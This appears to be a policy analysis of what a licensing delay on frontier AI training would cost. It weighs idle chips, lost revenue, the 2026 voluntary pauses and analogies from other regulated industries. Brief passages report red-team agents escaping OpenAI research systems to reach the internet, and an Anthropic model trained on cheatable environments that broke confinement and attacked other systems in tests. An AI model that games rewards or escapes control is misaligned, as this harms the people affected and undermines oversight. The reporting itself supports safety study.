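A month of waiting for a training licence could cost a large developer between nothing and several billion dollars, depending mainly on whether its chips are ready and what else they can be used for in the meantime. Society's loss differs from the developer's because some of the money the developer loses goes to its rivals, and users lose benefits that never appear in the developer's accounts.

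### Four kinds of loss

Chips lose value as better ones come out, whether or not anyone uses them. A developer with a finished cluster and no permission to train on it may be paying for idle hardware. If it rents the chips from a cloud company, that company still gets paid, so the loss to society is the work the chips could have done.

The developer also starts selling its new model later. Some customers will wait for it, some will keep paying for the older model, and some will switch to a competitor. Money spent with a competitor isn't lost to society, although the customers may get a slightly worse product.

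A delayed developer can also lose its lead, and with it staff, investors and long-term contracts. If these go to an equally careful rival, the delay mostly moves money between firms. The public loses if the rival is less careful or works for a hostile government.

Users also get the benefits later. A hospital might find flaws in its software a month later, or a laboratory might lose a month on a new drug. The developer's revenue understates these losses, because customers generally buy a product only if it is worth more to them than the price.

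| Loss | Who bears it first | Is it a loss to society? |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | Developer or its cloud company | Yes, up to the value of the work not done |
| Postponed revenue | Developer | Partly; some of it goes to rivals or arrives later |
| Lost position | Developer, its staff and investors | Mostly not, unless the firm that gains is more dangerous |
| Later benefits | Users | Yes |

Adding up all four would count some losses twice. A developer buys chips to earn revenue, so the cost of an idle cluster and the income it would have produced largely measure the same loss.

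### When waiting costs nothing

A review delays a training run only if it outlasts the developer's other preparations. Suppose a developer files its application ten weeks before its cluster is finished. On the estimates given earlier, a repeat applicant would have its answer in six to nine weeks and lose no time. A new applicant would wait 12 to 19 weeks, so its run would start two to nine weeks late. Adding a week to both reviews would delay only the new applicant's run, by another week.

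A regular wait also need not delay every model. If a developer applies for its next run while the current one is still using the chips, permission can arrive before the chips are free. Six-week reviews would then delay the developer at most once, when licensing began. But a developer needs results from small trial runs before it can apply, and those trials may depend on lessons from the model it is still training. In that case, the wait would recur with each model.

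### The cost of an idle cluster

The simplest estimate spreads the price of the chips over their useful life. If a developer writes off a hypothetical $40 billion cluster evenly over five years, each month costs about $0.67 billion. If other work, such as serving customers or running smaller experiments, fills 80 percent of the cluster, a month's delay wastes only the remaining 20 percent of that monthly cost, or about $0.13 billion.

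The share of the cluster that stays busy affects the cost of delay more than the write-off period does. Writing the cluster off over three years instead of five raises the monthly cost to $1.1 billion if it is idle, but only to $0.22 billion if it is 80 percent full. The lower figures are based on the assumption that the other work is as valuable as training, which is probably too generous because the developer built the cluster for training.

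Spending figures from 2026 suggest the real amounts could be higher. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts OpenAI's computing bill at around $750 billion through the end of the decade. That averages roughly $15 billion a month from December 2026. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) gives a similar rate, with $1.3 trillion for OpenAI and Anthropic together through the end of 2030.

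The share of this spending that a single training run would use is not public. If a run used a tenth of OpenAI's monthly average, leaving those chips idle for a month would cost about $1.5 billion. Keeping 80 percent of them busy would reduce that to about $0.3 billion. The average probably overstates today's spending, since the bill is likely to grow over the period. A developer would save some electricity while its chips were idle.

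Delay would be harder on newcomers, who have fewer other uses for their chips and face longer reviews. Suppose an established developer waits seven and a half weeks for review and keeps 80 percent of its $40 billion cluster busy with other work. It loses about $230 million, or 0.6 percent of the cluster's cost. A newcomer that waits 15 weeks and keeps only 20 percent of a $4 billion cluster busy loses about $184 million, or 4.6 percent.

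### Postponed revenue

The estimate is higher when based on the revenue of a fast-growing company. According to Bloomberg Opinion, Anthropic told investors that its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 50 percent more than in the previous quarter. At that growth rate, the next quarter's revenue would be $25.2 billion. If a delay pushed all growth back by a month, that quarter's revenue would instead be about $22 billion, or $3.2 billion less, and later quarters would also fall short for as long as the growth lasted.

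The true loss would probably be much smaller. Growth also comes from older models, new customers and more chips, which a delayed training run doesn't affect. Running the models costs money, so the developer would lose less profit than revenue.

A new model may add very little revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September 2026 and about the same at the end of November, despite the release of GPT-6.2. The Journal's sources attributed the flat revenue to a cool reception of the model. Releasing it a month later might have cost OpenAI almost nothing.

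A successful release can earn a lot, but much of that money might otherwise have gone to a competitor. Freedom Bunker describes a Journal chart of how businesses divided their spending between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's share rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent in the weeks after GPT-6 came out in September, then fell to the mid-30s. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Its users can switch unusually easily, so other businesses may switch less often.

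Many customers don't need the newest model. Bloomberg Opinion cites a September survey of 200 companies in which cheaper models with openly available weights accounted for more than a third of business use, up from 23 percent a year earlier. A month's delay to frontier models would barely affect that work, but it would matter more to someone waiting for an ability that no existing model has.

### What the 2026 pauses cost

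The best available evidence of what happens during a delay comes from 2026, when developers paused some of their own training. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), which takes place in simulated settings called environments.

| Developer and time | What stopped | How long | What it reported about cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its RL environments | About a month | No figure |
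| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | "Great cost and delays" from wider security work |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August; start date not public | As above |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | No figure |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | No figure |
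| Anthropic, November | Early training of its next model | Six weeks | "Costly delays" |

Neither company put a dollar amount on these costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes its "great cost" to meeting higher security standards for research. That work took a lot of engineering as well as time, so the cost of waiting can't be separated from the cost of the security work.

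Some of the chips stayed in use during the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. By 1 September it had restarted the large run but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

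The new precautions may end up costing more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. A two-week halt of that activity wastes at most half a month of computing, and the monitoring uses that much every two and a half months for as long as it continues.

Pauses may also take time to affect releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 just after its August pause, and *Anthropic has some alignment problems* suggests this was probably because the model had finished training before the pause. According to the same commentary, neither company stopped completely, and Anthropic's pause in RL was plausibly much more expensive than the accompanying pause in cyber evaluations.

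No incident forced Anthropic into its longest delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that early training of the next model would move from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company would use the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

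### What the time bought

OpenAI's 11-day pause in September produced the clearest benefits. AI agents that OpenAI had assigned to break out of its research systems found software flaws and configuration errors that let them reach the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI fixed these before training resumed on 1 October.

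Other people also benefited. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much popular web software, and attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions after OpenAI told them about it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During its freeze in April, Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of the RL environments it was using. Some were broken, and others let a model earn rewards by cheating. To find out how much this mattered, the company trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in simulated tests, the model broke out of its confinement and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave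 nearly as badly in the same tests.

Anthropic suspects that its checks prevented worse incidents, though it has an interest in that conclusion. The freeze did not prevent every incident, and the company thinks flawed environments it missed may have contributed to those it reported in July.

### A licensing delay is not voluntary

A month of imposed delay would probably cost more than a month of voluntary delay. A developer that pauses on its own can choose which work to stop, put its engineers on the problem, and start again as soon as it is satisfied. A licence applicant may have fixed everything weeks ago and still be waiting for an office with a backlog.

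A licensing delay would probably also achieve less on average than OpenAI's pause, which followed specific failures, when the company knew roughly where to look. A licensing office would have to review sound plans as well as flawed ones, and the time spent on the sound ones would provide only reassurance.

Licensing has an advantage over a voluntary pause because it can also hold back competitors. A company that stops alone risks losing customers to those that continue. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If every developer faced similar reviews that took about equally long, each would lose less of its competitive position.

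### When is another month worth having?

A regulator should continue a review for another month if

Δp × H > C,

where Δp is the fall in the probability of severe harm that the month brings, H is the size of the harm, and C is what the month costs society. If the month costs $1 billion and the harm would be $1 trillion, the fall has to exceed 0.1 percentage points. The table gives the break-even point for some other values.

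| Cost of the month | Harm of $100 billion | Harm of $1 trillion | Harm of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.13 billion | 0.13 points | 0.013 points | 0.0013 points |
| $0.67 billion | 0.67 points | 0.067 points | 0.0067 points |
| $1 billion | 1 point | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| $3 billion | 3 points | 0.3 points | 0.03 points |

The cost of delay in this rule should include what users lose but leave out money that only moves from the developer to a rival. The developer's estimate of its losses would include that money, so a regulator that accepted it could easily end the review too soon.

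The hard part is estimating the fall in probability. For a training review, it is roughly the chance that the plan has a serious flaw, times the chance that another month would find and fix it, times the chance that the flaw would otherwise cause severe harm. If these are 2 percent, 50 percent and 5 percent, the fall is 0.05 percentage points. For a $1 trillion harm, that reduction is worth $0.5 billion, which justifies a month of delay that costs $0.13 billion but not one that costs $1 billion. Nobody has good data on any of the three numbers, and a tenfold error in one of them changes the answer tenfold.

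Safety tests won't quickly establish how risky a system is. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of catastrophe. If the results were independent, a system with a 10 percent risk would pass five such tests in a row 59 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk would pass all five 33 percent of the time. Five passes would therefore tell reviewers very little about which of the two systems they had. Testing is also useless if officials would approve the system whatever the result.

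### Why the benefit shrinks

The gain from each extra month of delay tends to fall because there is less risk left to remove. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, stronger models and safety research. In the main scenario, putting all computing power into safety research halves the risk every 2.9 months. That figure comes from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements.

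The table applies that rate, and rates half and twice as fast, to a starting risk of 1 percent. The starting risk and the two other rates are illustrative. Each entry shows how many percentage points the risk falls during that month.

| Month | Half as fast | Gan's rate | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
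| 5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

With a break-even point of 0.1, waiting is worthwhile for four months at Gan's rate and three at the faster rate. At the slower rate, the first month is worthwhile and the second roughly breaks even. Bostrom finds the same pattern over longer periods. The longest waits make sense at intermediate rates of progress, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless.

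The benefit may shrink faster than this, because people usually solve the easy problems first. Reviewers will tend to catch an unlocked door or a missing trial run in the first few weeks and spend the later ones on questions that may have no clear answer. But if they find in week eight that the developer has badly underestimated what the model will do, the next month of review becomes much more valuable.

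The regulator therefore shouldn't fix the length of every review in advance. In Bostrom's model with tests, the best policy is to go ahead early if the results are good and keep working if they are bad. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about OpenAI's summer pause, saying that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

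### Delay as lost benefit

The strongest claims about the harm from delay concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The philosopher Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that a superintelligence might cure most diseases and even ageing. If so, delaying it by a month would result in about five million more deaths.

Bostrom begins with a simple calculation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but they would have about 1,400 years if a superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it immediately would raise average life expectancy if the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97 percent.

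This threshold compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and it relies on an average that can hide a terrible gamble, so it is not a recommendation. Bostrom then accounts for safety progress, a preference for earlier benefits, and most people's unwillingness to risk their lives on a coin toss for twice as many years. With these additions, the best course under many parameter settings is a pause of months or a few years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis of the same trade-off, finds that humanity might rationally accept risks of a few percent, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept higher risks.

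Even if each month of delay means five million lives lost, a short delay could still be justified. Five million is about 0.06 percent of the world's population. If every death counts equally and future generations don't count, a month's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.06 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower that threshold. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's support for rapid development abhorrent in present circumstances.

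Holding up one training run for a month is also unlikely to delay superintelligence by a month. Another developer might be only weeks behind, the delayed developer might make up some of the time, and the run might not contribute to superintelligence at all. Even with superintelligence, new medicines would still need trials.

Bostrom's timing argument, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", favours review before release over review before training. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. On this view, a month spent reviewing a training plan improves safety less than a month spent testing the finished system. However, his model assumes that the catastrophe happens at launch, so it leaves out theft and escape during training, which are the main reasons for a training licence.

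US officials who oppose a slowdown usually argue that China would use the time to catch up. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. A one-month delay would take up about a twelfth of that year. The leading country could keep its lead after one such delay, but would eventually lose it if every model were delayed by a month.

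### Delay as useful time

Amodei accepts the point about rivals but still wants to slow down. In a September 2026 essay, he argued that slowing the growth of AI abilities could allow a year or two for testing models, making them pursue the goals their developers intend, and learning how they work inside. According to Gan's summary, he also thinks current models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, a month of delay in 2026 would improve safety more than a month in 2023 would have.

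In November, Amodei repeated that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because its benefits are so large. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as wanting to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". By then, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for more coordination between developers. Anthropic supports a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down.

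Defenders who don't work for the developers can also use the delay, but a delay before training mainly helps them fix flaws that earlier models have already exposed.

Waiting alone doesn't make AI safer. Gan separates the danger of running a model of a given ability, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how much stronger it is. Slowing down without doing safety work adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. A training licence that left the developer waiting in a queue would have the same effect.

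Safety work also uses computing power that could go to other things. In Gan's scenario, one cautious policy cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research proves as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, another policy needs seven and a half months of concentrated safety work, and customers lose 4.1 percent. Both policies begin by taking all the computing power away from customers. During an ordinary licensing review, customers could keep using existing models, and might get faster service if those models ran on the chips waiting for the new training run.

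### Do chips and methods pile up during a wait?

A common objection is that while training is paused, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods in small experiments. When the large run starts, it may produce a bigger jump in ability than it would have earlier, with less warning. People in the field call the unused capacity an overhang. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) lists a hardware overhang among the factors that could increase the danger from AI.

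The effect grows with the length of the delay. Gan cites an estimate that the computation used for training has doubled about every six months, and *Certified Safe* describes algorithms as improving about fourfold a year. If both trends continued during a delay, a developer's effective computing power would grow by about 26 percent in one month, about 60 percent in nine weeks, and sixteenfold in a year. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long moratorium than against a review of a few weeks.

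A licence that limits both computation and predicted ability, like the fast-track terms outlined earlier, could also prevent much of the larger jump.

Extra chips can make a late start safer. In Gan's model, a developer that starts a year late has four times as much computing power. If it would normally use half its computing power to build stronger models, it could follow the same path with an eighth of the new total and use the rest for safety research or serving customers. But a company in a race would be tempted to use it all to catch up, and a simple training licence would not stop it from doing so within the licensed limits.

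Growth might also slow during a long wait. Developers buy chips partly to train models, and investors might provide less money if developers couldn't train. But Bloomberg Opinion describes a business in which serving customers already takes enormous amounts of computing, so demand for chips would probably continue during a delay in training. Small experiments would also continue unless the compute threshold were low enough to cover them.

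## Would delay push training outside the regime?

A year-long review might give an established developer reason to train abroad, but a review of a month or two would give it little reason to move. The developer could also avoid the wait without moving, by splitting or relabeling its runs so that none reaches the compute threshold. If it waits instead, a rival that was already outside the regime may gain ground.

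These problems need different remedies. A law that covers a company's training anywhere in the world can discourage it from moving, and better rules for counting computation can catch split runs. Neither affects foreign developers in countries that don't apply the licensing regime.

### When moving pays

A developer gains by moving if

N × m × c > K + L,

where N is the number of runs affected, m the months saved on each, c the monthly cost of delay, K the cost of moving, and L the expected loss of markets, chips or legal standing. Any wait in the new country reduces m.

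The hypothetical $40 billion cluster from the discussion of costs wastes $0.67 billion a month when idle. Its owner plans four large runs, each of which would have to wait in turn. If equivalent chips abroad cost an extra $2 billion, and moving carries a 10 percent chance of losing business worth $50 billion, K + L is $2 billion plus $5 billion, or $7 billion.

| Wait avoided on each run | Gain if the chips would stand idle | Gain if other work would fill 80 percent |
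|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $2.7 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 3 months | $8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 12 months | $32 billion | $6.4 billion |

If chips sit idle during the delay, moving training outside the regime breaks even at about 2.6 months, so a one-month review doesn't justify moving and a 12-month review clearly does. A repeat applicant whose review took six to nine weeks would save $3.7 billion to $5.5 billion by moving, which isn't enough to justify it. If the applicant also spent five months in a queue, the savings would rise to $17 billion or more, and moving would be worthwhile. Understaffing could therefore drive developers away by creating queues, even if the review itself were short.

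The last column leaves out lost revenue. After a year of waiting, a developer would probably have lost enough customers to make moving worthwhile even if its chips had stayed busy. But a new cluster can take a year or more to build, so a developer that can't rent one would save no time on its first runs.

L is the hardest term to estimate and the one governments can influence most. In other industries, companies have moved easily when L was small.

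### Drug trials in Australia and China

Small American drug companies often run their first human trial in Australia. Under its notification scheme, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and the company then notifies the national regulator, which normally doesn't assess the data first. The FDA's review takes only 30 days, so avoiding it can't save much more than a month. Companies probably save more time on preparation, since the FDA asks for more documentation.

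Another explanation is that Australia refunds up to 43.5 percent of eligible research spending to companies with a turnover below A$20 million. A $5 million trial could bring a refund of almost $2.2 million. Many of these companies might run their trials there even if FDA review took only a day.

Drug companies also lose very little by going abroad, because the FDA accepts data from foreign trials that meet its standards. A company can start trials in Australia and still apply to sell the drug in the United States. The equivalent in AI would be a regime that let a developer train a model anywhere and then release it in member countries on the usual terms.

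China is a less clear case. Since 2018, companies there have been able to start a trial if the regulator doesn't object within 60 working days, or about 12 weeks, nearly three times the American wait. In 2025 China introduced a 30-working-day route for some innovative drugs, but early trials were already growing rapidly, so a shorter official review can't be the main reason for the growth. Lower costs, easier patient recruitment and a growing domestic industry all helped. Hospital doctors can also run some early studies without the drug regulator's full review, so the official review period overstates the wait for first results.

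The FDA has sometimes refused to rely on Chinese data. In 2022 its advisers voted 14 to 1 that sintilimab, a cancer drug tested only in China, needed another trial relevant to American patients, and the agency then declined to approve it. A company that saved months by starting trials abroad could therefore lose years getting approval. But the FDA objected to the quality and relevance of the evidence, and wasn't trying to stop companies from testing abroad.

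### How often polluters move

Economists have studied a similar question for decades, whether strict environmental rules push polluting industries into countries with lax ones. They call these countries "pollution havens".

*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, those costs accounted for about 10 percent of the total increase in trade.

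Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, studied companies that already operated in several countries. American clean-air rules led the regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. The companies did not favour poor countries. They mostly shifted some production abroad rather than leaving altogether, and a large AI developer with data centres in several countries could do the same.

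The effects are modest partly because heavy polluters are often hard to move. A cement works has to be near its limestone and its customers, and a steel mill is expensive to rebuild. AI training is easier to move in one respect, because engineers can run a distant cluster over the internet, but suitable clusters are scarce. Pollution rules also raise the cost of every tonne a factory makes, while a training review may cost nothing if the developer files early enough. The pollution studies therefore give reason to doubt predictions of a mass exit, but they can't be used to estimate the percentage of AI training that would leave.

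### The New York virtual-currency licence

In June 2015 New York finalised the BitLicense, a licence for companies that handle virtual currency for its residents. According to Reason, 22 companies applied and ten announced that they would stop serving New Yorkers. WAMC (2015) names 11 that left, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex, and four that stayed. By Reason's count, ten of the 32 companies whose choice was visible, or about 31 percent, chose to leave. The true share could be higher or lower, because some companies may have left quietly and others never had customers there.

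Waiting can't have caused the first departures, because they came before any application could have been late. Roberts (2015), in *Bitcoin company ditches New York, blaming new regulations*, reports that ShapeShift, which let people swap currencies without opening an account, cut off New York about a week after the state released the rule. The company seems to have objected to the requirements themselves, which would have been hard to meet with a service that needed no account. LocalBitcoins complained of the time, expense and difficulty of applying. The industry group Coin Center, in *Startup exodus from New York highlights BitLicense’s threat to innovation*, treats the departures as evidence against the licence but acknowledges that the companies' reasons varied.

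The long delays came later. By October 2016 the state had issued two BitLicenses and denied four applications. Applicants had withdrawn another four, and 15 were still pending, according to Fortune (2016). The head of the agency had left just after the rules came into force, and some of the senior staff who understood them soon followed. After nearly three years, only four companies had licenses (Wieczner 2018). The delays mainly affected newcomers, because companies already serving New Yorkers could keep operating while the state considered their applications.

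The bitcoin startups reported to have left New York did so by refusing customers there, and none had to move. The state's rule applied to anyone who served its residents, so moving an office would not have helped. Kraken's office was already in San Francisco, as a photograph in *Behind the “exodus” of bitcoin startups from New York* (Roberts, 2015) shows.

New York has about 6 percent of the American population, and a small company could give up that market. An AI developer would find it much harder to give up the United States or the European Union, but it might well give up a single small country that tied market access to a training licence, as companies did with New York.

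### Seabed mining outside the treaty

Deep-sea mining is the closest parallel to an international regime for AI training. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) controls mining in international waters under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It has more than 170 members, but the United States never joined the treaty.

The ISA began work in 2014 on rules for commercial mining, and without them no company could get an ordinary mining contract. Under a 1994 agreement, a member state whose company intends to apply can ask the ISA's council to finish the rules within two years. If the council misses that deadline, it must still consider and provisionally approve any pending application, though members disagree about whether this provision obliges them to say yes.

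Nauru, a Pacific island state, used the provision in a letter of 25 June 2021, according to the International Seabed Authority (2021). It was acting for Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 with no rules in place, which Nauru (2023) called a direct breach of the council's obligations.

The ISA did not finish the rules by the deadline, and The Metals Company did not test whether the missed deadline entitled NORI to a contract. In March 2025 the company announced that another subsidiary would apply under a 1980 American law. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the ISA's secretary-general warned that unilateral mining would violate international law. In April, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed-mining permits, as Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal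 Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes.

In mid-November 2026, the company still had no American permit to mine. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which decides on these permits, had reached the following stage:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The company first applies |
| 19 March 2026 | NOAA receives an amended application that combines exploration and mining |
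| 28 April 2026 | NOAA finds the application complete |
| 19 August 2026 | NOAA publishes it for comment |
| 19 October 2026 | Comments close, with more than 1,600 received |
| Mid-December 2026 | NOAA expects to decide on certification, after missing an end-of-October date |
| Before the last quarter of 2027 | The company expects its permit |

Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes the December decision as one on the exploration licence and mining permit. The company's own update, *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026), shows that it covers only certification, a finding that the company has the money and technical ability and that its plan meets the legal requirements. NOAA would still have to assess the environmental effects, take comments on a draft of that assessment,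 and make a final decision. NOAA's August notice, *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), announced only that the application was complete and open for comment.

If the permit arrives when the company expects, the American route will have taken about two and a half years. Some of that time came from the company's own changes. The new application raised the proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA’s Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). A developer that leaves one regime because of delay can evidently face a long review in the next.

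The outside route also brought lawsuits. In May 2026 NOAA certified a separate, exploration-only application by the company. Two conservation groups sued in September, arguing that the agency had withheld relevant material from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

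It is hard to blame slow review for the company's departure, because the ISA had no mining rules to review an application under. That is closer to waiting for a new AI regulator to open than to waiting for its decision. The company also had a friendly government to turn to. The chair of the ISA's technical commission reported in July 2026 that many other contractors had spent significantly less on exploration than planned and blamed the missing rules. For them, delay led to less activity inside the regime, although some may also have had trouble raising money.

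The Metals Company did not leave the ISA system completely either. The environmental news site Mongabay (2026) reports that in July 2026 the ISA extended NORI's exploration contract by five years, even though its sister company was seeking American permits for many of the same areas. The ISA had been investigating since 2025 whether the group was breaking its contracts. In July, an international tribunal let the inquiry continue but required the ISA to treat the companies fairly. So far, the group has faced few consequences for keeping a place in both systems.

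The mining company still depends on countries inside the treaty. Its offshore partner, Allseas, is based in Switzerland, and the first nodules may go to a processing plant in Japan. Both countries are ISA members. If they refused to handle minerals mined without ISA approval, an American permit would be worth much less. An AI developer abroad would be in a similar position if its chips, repairs or customers came from member countries.

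### Where could a developer go?

The computing power for frontier training is concentrated in a few countries. In Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, about 75 percent of the computing performance was in the United States and 15 percent in China. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's capacity, so the shares are approximate. Large sites are also planned elsewhere. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

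An American developer could train at a site like that, but the United States keeps a lot of control over it. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The US government can restrict exports of the chips and has repeatedly changed the terms on which other countries may buy them. A regime that included the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could make it very hard to equip a new frontier cluster outside China.

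Renting is easier than building, especially for smaller runs. An H100-class chip, Nvidia's leading product in 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second at best and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need about 29,000 such chips for 100 days. Few cloud companies could supply that many without knowing what the customer was doing, though newer chips would reduce the number needed. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold that ControlAI proposes, would need only about 2,900 H100-class chips for the same period.

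The *Wall Street Journal* described such a case in June 2025. Four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because their company had rented about 300 servers there with Nvidia chips that it couldn't buy at home. If each server held eight H100-class chips, the cluster could have performed about 8 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, which is just under the lower threshold and about a twelfth of the higher one. A low threshold would thus cover more runs that developers could easily move, including many that pose little danger.

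### Rivals that were never inside

A developer that stays under the regime and waits for a license may lose ground to a rival that never had to apply. How much this matters depends on how far behind the rival is.

Chinese models trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests. That is within the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months. Models with openly available weights were about three months behind the best model of any kind in late 2025. The two comparisons used different methods, so the second doesn't show that China was only three months behind. Both gaps may have changed during 2026, and neither includes unreleased models.

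A single two-month wait would cut a seven-month lead to five months. Recurring waits are more serious. Suppose the leader normally produces a new generation every six months, and each one is delayed by a month. In three years the leader would complete about five generations instead of six, and end up roughly five months behind where it would have been. If the rival kept its pace, the lead would fall to about two months.

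The rival might not keep its pace, though. Followers learn from the leader's published methods, train on its models' answers, and sometimes steal from it, so if the leader slows down, they have less to copy. But a country that is behind in chips could still overtake the leader if it found a better method, and a licence that delayed only its competitors would help it.

National borders don't stop a developer in a member country from downloading an open foreign model and building on it, and the developer may then need much less training of its own. If the office counts all the computation that went into the resulting model, even a small addition could require a licence, but if it counts only the developer's share, a powerful model might not require one. The office could avoid both extremes by requiring a licence only when the addition is large or is meant to add a dangerous ability, but it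 would need to know roughly what the foreign model could already do.

### Splitting and relabelling

Some ways of splitting a run are easier to stop than others. If the licensing threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP could train the model in four stages, each below the threshold and each continuing from the last. This would preserve nearly all the model's ability, but the office could prevent it by adding up the compute used in every stage. Training four separate smaller models would be harder to count as one run, but the result would usually be weaker than a single large model.

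Other methods are more awkward:

- An affiliate or a friendly company could train part of the model.
- The developer could use one large model to write training material for another, and leave the first model's work out of the total.
- Staff could describe reinforcement learning as testing or product research.
- The developer could train a smaller model and let it spend more computation on each answer, which involves no extra training at all.

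A long review also gives developers more reason to stay just below the threshold. If algorithms keep improving about fourfold a year, a run just under 10^26 FLOP could match a 3 × 10^26 FLOP run done today after about nine and a half months. A developer facing a 12-month review could do as well by improving its methods, without applying for a license.

The remedy is a broad counting rule backed by records that the developer doesn't control. Proposals already tend to count all the training behind a model, and the law could also count work by affiliates and computation used to produce training data. Cloud companies could report customers whose use approached the threshold, and the office could compare a developer's claims with its chip purchases and electricity bills. *Certified Safe* recommends more research on tracking and detecting large-scale computing, along with stronger protection for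 whistleblowers. Employees may be the best source on whether training has been relabelled as testing, since the bills for the two look much the same.

None of this covers a small training run that produces a dangerous model. To cover such runs, the law needs a second trigger based on the model's measured abilities, like the pause rule suggested for fast-track runs.

### Rules that follow the company

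A law can cover every large training run that a domestic company or its subsidiaries carry out, wherever the chips are. Under such a law, a developer saves no time by renting a cluster abroad, so m in the condition for moving falls to zero. To get outside the regime, it would have to become a foreign company as well as move its training abroad.

In June 2026, the US government showed how far its power over a company can reach. Its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted from 12 to 30 June (Mondaq, 2026). The order barred access by foreign nationals and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell users' nationalities, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June, the government let a limited set of vetted users back into Mythos 5.

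Nobody has used such controls to license training, but they suggest that the US government would still have clear authority over an American developer with a cluster in Abu Dhabi. Export rules could also restrict the developer from transferring code, weights and technical help to a new foreign company.

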